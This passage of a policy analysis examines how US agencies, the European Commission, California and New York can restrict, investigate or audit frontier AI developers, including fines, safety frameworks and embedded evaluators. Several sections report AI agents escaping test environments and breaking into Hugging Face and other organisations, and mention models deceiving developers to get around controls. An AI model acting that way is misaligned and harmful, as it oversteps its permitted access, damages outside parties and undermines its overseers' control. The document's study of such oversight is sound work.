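During the same dispute, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets the president make companies accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. Amodei said in February that the threat was meant to force Anthropic to remove its two restrictions. He pointed out that the government was calling Claude both a security risk and essential to security.

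The Pentagon chose the designation, so nobody knows whether the threat would have worked. The Act clearly lets the government have its orders filled first for a product that a company already sells. It is much less clear whether the Act lets the government make a company build a version that it has refused to sell to anyone. If it does, the government could order a release that the developer had decided against.

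A government can also influence developers as a customer. It is entitled to turn down a product whose terms it dislikes, and the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon could have wound down its contract with Anthropic in the ordinary way. That would have put little pressure on Anthropic, because the contract was worth $200 million and investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026. The designation threatened far more of Anthropic's business because it involved other contractors.

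The government's purchasing terms can also change what other customers get. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards for truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A developer could make a separate version for the government, but might find it cheaper to change the model for everyone. Agencies could also set safety conditions, such as refusing to buy models that no outsider has tested. Such a condition needs no new law and is easy to reverse, but a developer that can do without the government's money can ignore it.

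### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC began investigating AI developers in the summer of 2026, and the inquiry became public on 30 September (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). On 15 October, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) revealed that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency confirmed this to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

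The FTC has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long. The agency reportedly also wants senior executives to testify, and Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC plans to send demands to other AI companies later.

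The FTC can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. It has used this power against businesses that failed to take reasonable care of customers' data, and it might similarly argue that an AI developer tested dangerous agents without reasonable precautions. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in a cybersecurity test go on to hack somebody. But unfairness law is about injury to consumers, and the best-known victim of such a test, Hugging Face, is a company. OpenAI could argue that the incident calls for another kind of lawsuit.

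A deception case would depend on what the company had told the public. If a developer advertises safeguards that it knows don't work, the FTC has a familiar kind of case. A developer that promises little is harder to accuse of deception, so this enforcement could encourage companies to publish vaguer safety commitments.

The inquiry does not stop either company from releasing anything, but a settlement could affect later deployments. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. An order against a frontier developer could require outside checks or restrict a particular use, but it would probably come long after the incident that led to it.

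### Why officials use these laws, and what follows

Officials can use these laws as soon as a problem appears, without waiting for Congress to pass a new one. If officials believed in June that anyone could turn Fable 5 into Mythos 5, they could hardly have waited years for a better statute. Lutnick also didn't need a vote, a hearing or another department's agreement.

Officials can still threaten to use these powers after they stop using them. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the executive order's review process. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that the government might not wait for its own tests, since it acted against Anthropic before the testing process existed.

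Because these laws were written for other problems, officials have to describe an AI risk in terms the laws recognise. Lutnick's letter was about exports and foreign military intelligence, so other developers could not learn from it how serious a bypass must be before the government shuts a model down. The case also showed that a warning from another company can start the process. Amazon sells Anthropic's models but also makes its own. Its report may have been sincere, but a less scrupulous competitor could abuse the same process.

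Broad discretion also makes it hard to know why officials acted. Allies of the administration deny that Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon influenced the June order, the Brennan Center notes, and there is no public proof that it did. But Anthropic was preparing to go public and had much to lose from a government that could switch off its products, which Bove suggests gave it a reason to make peace. Fear of such an order could lead a developer to drop a safety restriction that officials dislike as easily as to improve a weak safeguard.

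Members of both parties raised these concerns at Kessler's hearing. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

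The legal uncertainty is also a problem for the government. If a court decides that using a model is not an export, the Commerce Department will lose this power, perhaps during a real emergency. Mayer Brown warns that if the department wins, the same reasoning could apply to any company that offers AI over the internet to foreign customers or lets foreign employees work on it.

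## The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, take an AI model off the market. The Commission's AI Office does most of the enforcement work. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. An amending law has delayed other parts of the Act until late 2027 and 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

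The Act lets a developer launch a model without anyone's approval and has no review window like the American one. If the Commission suspects a problem, it can use increasingly intrusive powers.

### Which models pose systemic risk

Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, has to document the model and respect copyright. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable or so widely used that a failure could do large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act. The European Commission can designate other models based on their tested capabilities, number of users or access to tools.

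A developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is building such a model. It can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power, and it can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation. Unless one of these succeeds, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

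### Risks a developer promises not to accept

Article 55 of the Act states these stricter duties in a few lines. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, turns them into detailed commitments. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta declined in 2025. A developer that does not sign has to show compliance in some other way.

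The fourth commitment in the Code's safety chapter bears most directly on releases. For each systemic risk, the signatory writes down in advance how much risk it will accept, usually by defining tiers of measurable capability, including at least one that its models have not yet reached. For hacking, a developer might set one tier at exploiting known flaws and a higher one at breaking into well-defended networks without help. The signatory then tests the model, leaves a safety margin in case the tests or safeguards are worse than they look, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the signatory has promised not to go ahead. It can add safeguards and assess the model again, restrict the release, or withdraw a model that is already available.

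The developer still chooses its own tiers, so a careless company could set them too high. But once it has written them down, the AI Office can check the company's releases against them. The Code also requires signatories to say who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. After an accident, a company that has assigned these roles will find it harder to claim that nobody was in charge.

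### Alerts, questions and tests

According to the European Commission, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can prompt an investigation by issuing a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. It must describe the facts and give its reasons. According to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a majority of the members must agree, or 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The developer has no formal role at this stage, and an alert does not restrict it. The Commission can investigate after informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, or take no action. It can also investigate without an alert.

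Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and other information from the developer. It has to show only that it needs the information to check compliance, not that the developer has broken a rule. It must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, as well as the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The AI Office may hold formal talks first, which the Act calls a "structured dialogue". The developer can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. A complete and accurate answer satisfies the request, though the Commission can send another.

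If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can test the model itself under Article 92. The article also lets it test a model to investigate a systemic risk, without requiring it to try written questions first. Either way, it must consult the Board, and its request for access must give reasons and a deadline.

The Commission's procedural rules, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow much deeper access than a customer gets. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code, the servers that host the model and every level of access the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, which prevents the company from studying the tests and preparing the model for them. The Commission may appoint outside experts, and the developer can object if it thinks one is not independent. The rules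 set no deadline for finishing an evaluation.

### Restricting or withdrawing a model

Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measures "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask a developer to meet its basic duties under Articles 53 and 54. It can ask for safeguards if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the EU. It can also ask the developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from sale or recall it from existing customers.

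The article is oddly drafted. The first measure leaves out Article 55, so, for example, the Commission cannot use it to make a developer report serious incidents. It would instead have to fine the developer for the breach, or evaluate the model and then request safeguards. Withdrawal, the strongest measure, also has the loosest conditions. The Commission can request safeguards only after an evaluation raises a serious concern, but the text requires only that a withdrawal be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably still demand strong evidence, because EU law requires such measures to be proportionate.

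Although the Act calls these measures requests, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. During a structured dialogue, the developer can instead offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, a company with a weak classifier might promise to repair it and keep a hacking function from unverified customers in the meantime. The model would stay on sale, and the Commission would get an enforceable promise without having to prove a breach. If the company breaks its promise or has misled the Commission, the Commission can reopen the case.

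Article 93 sets no expiry date for a restriction and no test for lifting it. A developer that had fixed the problem would have to persuade the Commission, or a court, that the restriction was no longer proportionate.

The procedural regulation also lets the Commission act faster in emergencies. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it makes a preliminary finding that a developer has broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The regulation sets no maximum duration for these measures. The Act's articles on the Commission's powers don't mention interim measures, so a developer could argue that the Commission has used procedural rules to give itself a new power.

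Under Article 94, developers have the procedural rights that EU product law gives to manufacturers. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how the developer can challenge it. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the measure takes effect. If the matter is too urgent for that, the Commission must hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. The developer can also sue in the EU's General Court, but the measure stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

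### Are the fines large enough?

The Commission can fine a developer under Article 101 if it finds that the developer deliberately or negligently broke the Act, gave false or incomplete information, refused access to a model or ignored a requested measure. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages, and can see the documents behind the findings. The Commission then either imposes a fine or closes the case. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

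The maximum is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. Three per cent of a year's turnover is

0.03 × 365 ≈ 11 days of sales.

The maximum fine is a smaller share of current sales for a fast-growing company. If the company's sales have tripled since the year used in the calculation, the maximum equals less than four days of current sales.

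To judge whether this deters anyone, suppose that a developer makes a fifth of its worldwide sales in the EU. The Commission asks it to withdraw a model that brings in half of that revenue, and the developer keeps 40 per cent of the money after paying to run the model. These shares are invented. Each day of defiance then earns

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04 days of worldwide sales.

The maximum fine is a stronger deterrent than its size, about 11 days of worldwide sales, might suggest. The developer would have to defy the Commission for about 274 days to earn it back, because the Commission calculates the fine on worldwide turnover while the developer gains only from its European sales. If the developer's sales have tripled, it would need only 91 days. If it also sees only a one-in-three chance of having to pay, it would need 30.

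Losing the European market would cost the developer more. With the same shares, its whole EU business earns

0.2 × 0.4 × 365 ≈ 29 days of worldwide sales

every year, almost three times the maximum fine. Some customers might leave even earlier, since a bank would hesitate to build its systems around a model that it could soon lose. However, the Commission cannot switch off a hosted model itself. If a developer ignored a request to withdraw one, the Commission would have to rely on fines and on the reluctance of cloud companies and customers to keep using it.

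### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission describes informal talks with developers as a "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if talks are not enough. It began using them within a month. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) calls the requests a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

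The Commission sent two sets of requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one, it asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Much of this first round therefore seems to have concerned copyright and transparency, even though it followed a summer of hacking incidents. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

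By October, the Commission was looking into the Hugging Face attack itself, as well as tests in which Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation of both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and then sent formal requests.

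On 6 November, the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen saying that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened and which took place in Europe. It had learned of some from the press, and Virkkunen said that developers sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. The duty to report incidents is of limited use if the developer has not noticed them.

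In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. By then, there were no public reports that the Commission had used these powers to fine a developer or restrict a model, or that a developer had refused a request or challenged one in court.

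### Does the Act cover tests that go wrong?

Formal proceedings would probably begin with a dispute over whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers have argued that this exemption covers the incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but says they start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could also treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment.

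The official's argument reads the text too broadly, because breaking into a company is not the same as offering it a product. The Commission might do better with another part of the Act, which excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. The agents did reach real computers, although OpenAI could reply that it never meant them to. The Commission would have its strongest case if the escaped model was already on sale, but accounts differ on whether it was.

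Even if the Act applies, withdrawing a model from sale would not stop its developer from testing it unsafely. Binding commitments to isolate test environments would address that risk more directly.

### Slow steps and absent models

If the Commission restricts a model, it will usually have a file of questions, answers and test results that a court can examine. When the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models in June, the company had only verbal evidence to respond to. The Commission can also stop at the mildest step that solves the problem.

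The disadvantage is that this process is slow. The Commission sent its November questions 108 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and 96 days after gaining its powers. In the meantime, OpenAI had begun releasing Astra, a more capable model. Interim measures would be quicker, but the Commission would need enough evidence for a preliminary finding, and in November it was still asking how many incidents there had been.

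The AI Office also has few specialists for the number of companies it oversees. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Office was adding 38 people as its new powers took effect, KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports. Staff will need secure facilities and considerable skill to use access to a frontier model's weights. In its *Call for participants*, the Commission asks outside experts for advice on embedded evaluations, so it is still deciding how to run them.

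According to Bloomberg, formal enforcement proceedings could also worsen relations with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

A developer can avoid much of this by keeping a model out of Europe. Technology companies have done so before, mostly because of privacy law. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in about 180 countries in May 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July. In 2024, Meta said it would withhold a model that handles images as well as text because European regulation was too unpredictable.

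On the invented figures above, a month without European sales would cost a developer only about 2.4 days of worldwide sales. Withholding a single model while European customers kept using an older one would cost less. A developer can therefore credibly threaten to delay a model in Europe for a few weeks, though leaving permanently would cost it much more.

If a developer withholds a model from the EU, most of the Act does not apply to it, because the duties depend on offering the model there. The Commission would keep its powers over the developer's other models in the EU, but it would have a much weaker claim to examine the new one. Europe would still face some of the risk. Criminals elsewhere could use the model to attack a European hospital, while the hospital's security staff could not use it to find the flaws first. If the developer published the weights in another country, people in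 Europe could still download them.

Voluntary access can help in the meantime. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. But a developer sets the terms of voluntary access and can withdraw it. Under Article 92, the Commission can demand access and fine a developer that refuses.

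## Published safety plans and the auditors who check them

The EU's Code of Practice has developers write down how much risk they will accept, and the Commission can withdraw a model if problems arise. California and New York also rely on published plans, but neither state can withdraw a model. Developers there still decide what to release and when, and must publish a safety framework that states which severe risks they test for and what they will do about them. The state can sue a developer that breaks its framework. Because developers set much of their own standard, outsiders need a way to check whether they have met it.

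### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they decide a capability is dangerous, what safeguards they apply and how they use outside assessors. It must also explain how they review their tests and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house.

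SB 53 does not set a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. A company could comply with a plan that never delayed a release, as long as it described the plan honestly.

When the company deploys a new or substantially changed model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use. This gives the state some information about models the company never releases, although the company makes the assessment itself and the public does not see it.

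The duty to report incidents is narrow. It covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which has the same casualty and damage thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act, and loss of control that kills or injures someone. The Hugging Face attack involved neither, as far as anyone has reported. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception are exempt, but OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, so the state could argue that the attack was reportable. It would have to show both the deception and the increased risk.

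Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI takes in that much in 8 to 13 minutes, based on the revenue estimates used earlier for emergency orders. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. A single fine is a weak deterrent, though a court ruling that a developer broke its own safety plan could drive away customers.

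SB 53 gives the state no new power to inspect a developer, so it relies heavily on employees to report dangers. Developers may not retaliate against staff who manage serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

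A state can also use a developer's safety promises against it under older laws. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. In its complaint, the state calls the company's safety promises deceptive, Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports.

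### The ban that New York removed

In 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would "create an unreasonable ..." (quoted in Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). A developer could have broken this rule even while following its own plan. The bill also required an annual independent audit. It covered some cheaper models too. According to the National Law Review, a model trained on a frontier model's outputs counted if the computing cost more than $5 million.

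Governor Kathy Hochul wanted changes to New York's RAISE Act before she signed it. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) cites a person familiar with the talks who said that the ban on releases, the requirement for detailed safety standards and incident reporting had been removed. Incident reporting was back in the version described in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendment passed the Senate by 58 votes to 1, and she signed it on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. It repealed the original article and replaced it with one modelled on California's law. The new article does not include the ban on releases or the annual audit.

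Hochul presented the result as a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. Developers do benefit from having one set of rules, and the ban's "unreasonable risk" standard would have given them little guidance before a court interpreted it. But courts already apply similarly vague standards in negligence cases, and the ban was the only part of the bill that could have stopped a release the developer's own plan allowed. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, still said the law "raised the floor" for AI safety legislation.

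*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the amended law uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. The main differences are these:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
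| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |

New York kept one condition on deployment. Under the Assembly's text of the amendment to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement names the company's owners and contacts, so a registered developer with a dangerous model would still meet the condition. Developers must also pay the new office's costs, which makes it harder for opponents to weaken the law by cutting the office's budget.

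### When the developer rewrites its plan

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 and promised to pause if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

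Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME magazine that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would help nobody. The company also argued that its tests often did not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing regular Risk Reports.

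Kaplan's argument has some force, because a pause by the most careful developer could let a careless one take the lead. But the pledge would only have mattered when the company had a strong reason not to pause, and it usually has one when rivals are close behind. Chris Painter of METR, who read an early draft, told TIME that the change was understandable, but worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Anthropic still delayed training a model later in 2026, but without the pledge it was free to decide when to delay and for how long.

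SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic made the change. The law lets a developer rewrite its framework at any time. If the revision is a "material modification", the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no state official has to approve the justification. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification".

With 30 days to publish its reasons, a developer could also loosen its plan on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish four weeks later. Its lawyers would probably advise publishing first, because the attorney general could argue that the old plan remained binding until then. A legislature could prevent this by requiring 30 days' notice before a looser plan took effect.

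Developers can also keep their more ambitious promises out of their legal compliance frameworks. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, and OpenAI has one for Californian and European law. If a pledge appears only in a company's voluntary policy, deleting it may not change the compliance framework. SB 53 still forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them.

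The FRONTIER Act would limit how far a developer could weaken its safety plan. According to the summary from Lori Trahan's office, the new Under Secretary for AI Security would write minimum requirements for these plans and define which changes count as material.

### What an auditor would check

An auditor can check whether a developer followed its safety plan (a compliance audit) or whether the plan is good enough to control the risk. A developer with a very weak plan could pass every compliance audit.

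The states have mostly considered compliance audits. An early version of California's SB 53 required them annually from 2030, to give a new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* recounts that legislators removed the requirement, although the state's expert advisers had recommended third-party audits. Illinois has since adopted SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. Until then, developers can release models without a state-required audit of their safety plans.

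California has instead begun to regulate the auditors, through SB 813 and AB 1405. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the state's new laws as creating "an AI auditor validation process". As drafted in 2025, AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state and allowed the public to report their misconduct. SB 813 began as a more ambitious scheme in which the attorney general would approve private bodies to certify models. Certification would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits, so a lenient body could have shielded a developer from claims by people its model had hurt. The attorney general could have withdrawn approval from a body that lost its independence from the industry, used outdated methods or certified a model that went on to cause serious harm.

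The FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of check. A developer with revenue above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would need an annual compliance audit. It would have to publish a redacted report and send it to the Under Secretary and the attorneys general, who could seek penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation. The developer would choose the organisation and presumably pay it. In return for its licence, the organisation would accept oversight by the Under Secretary. It could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the developer's safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

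The bill defines catastrophic risk as "acceptable" when the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Specialists in testing for dangerous capabilities would therefore also have to estimate the model's benefits. A developer could use an optimistic forecast of medical discoveries to justify a considerable risk to people who never agreed to it.

The organisation cannot stop a release itself, but if it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then consider an emergency order. A finding of poor safeguards without imminent danger does not trigger this referral.

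Trahan's summary lists no grounds for revoking a licence and leaves licensing and oversight to the Under Secretary's rules. Those rules would matter a great deal to an organisation with only a few possible clients. Under the bill, Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, would also report every year on whether the organisations are independent of the AI industry.

### Evidence from other kinds of auditing

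Financial auditors have long had to judge the companies that pay them. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. It approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which bans auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and puts independent directors, rather than managers, in charge of hiring the auditor. The act also requires the lead audit partner to rotate after five years, and it created a public board to inspect audit firms.

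Studies differ on whether selling other services to clients compromises auditors' work. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found in 2002 that companies that paid their auditors more for other services showed more signs of manipulating their earnings. In the same year, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found that such fees did not make auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail. Concern for their reputations may explain why some auditors remain honest despite these fees.

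The power to choose the auditor may matter more. Lennox (2000) estimated that British companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite decisions about whether to change auditors. This suggests that companies succeeded in getting more lenient opinions by choosing when to keep or replace their auditors.

The best experiment was on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) left some factories to choose and pay their auditors as usual. For others, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. They later added bonuses for accuracy. The assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The researchers changed several things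 at once, so their results do not show how much each change contributed.

Some invented numbers show why these changes might work together. Suppose an auditor expects $10 million in future profit from a developer, and a damning report brings a 50 per cent chance of losing the client. An honest report then costs the auditor, on average,

0.5 × $10 million = $5 million.

A false report costs it $40 million if a regulator discovers the problem. With a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the expected cost is

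0.05 × $40 million = $2 million,

so lying pays. The regulator would have to raise the chance of discovery above 12.5 per cent to change that. If the auditor also expects to make $30 million from consulting for the same developer, the chance would have to exceed 50 per cent. If a public body assigns the auditor for a fixed term, and the auditor has no other business with the developer, an honest report costs it nothing, and even occasional checks are enough.

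Independence doesn't guarantee good work. The American board that inspects financial audits found serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of those it reviewed in 2023. It deliberately picks riskier audits, and a deficiency means the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, which may still have been correct. But financial auditors at least have detailed accounting standards to apply, while AI evaluators are still working out how to measure many of the risks.

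### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Crowell & Moring, each company promises in the one-page document to have controls on its models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor to assess them, and an independent board committee to receive the reports.

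The document says only that it may make sense to turn these voluntary commitments into law "over time". A company that ignores the document faces no direct penalty, though one that falsely told the public it had complied could face a deception case.

The signatories agreed dates with the administration on 3 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired on time could therefore start work a month before there are any standards for it to apply, as it is supposed to. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls the accord "nonbinding" even with the new dates.

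The companies also plan to meet regularly to set standards. Shared standards would make audits easier to compare, but the companies would be setting the standards they are audited against. Crowell & Moring add that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued developers for allegedly coordinating the pace of AI development.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An annual auditor arrives after most decisions are final. An embedded evaluator, an outside tester with standing access inside a developer, can examine models and safeguards while the company is still working on them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Apollo is an evaluator and would gain from the arrangement, but the timing of the attack supports its argument.

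Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 that Anthropic would embed evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six-person team has company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them.

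Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates. Accenture has a different conflict of interest. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since their partnership began in December 2025. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing significant business ties of this kind, and Sarbanes–Oxley restricts many similar ties in financial auditing. Anthropic was also discussing pilots that non-profits would fund themselves, which would avoid this conflict but make the work depend on donors.

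OpenAI named its four evaluators on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will look for models that try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.
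- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though ITPro reports that it will also publish findings.

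OpenAI gives each team the access it considers necessary for that evaluation, which can include source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge, because Anthropic had promised access like an employee's. The difference matters most for unexpected problems, because an evaluator with an employee's access can follow a suspicious result into another team's work, while one with a fixed assignment may have to ask permission.

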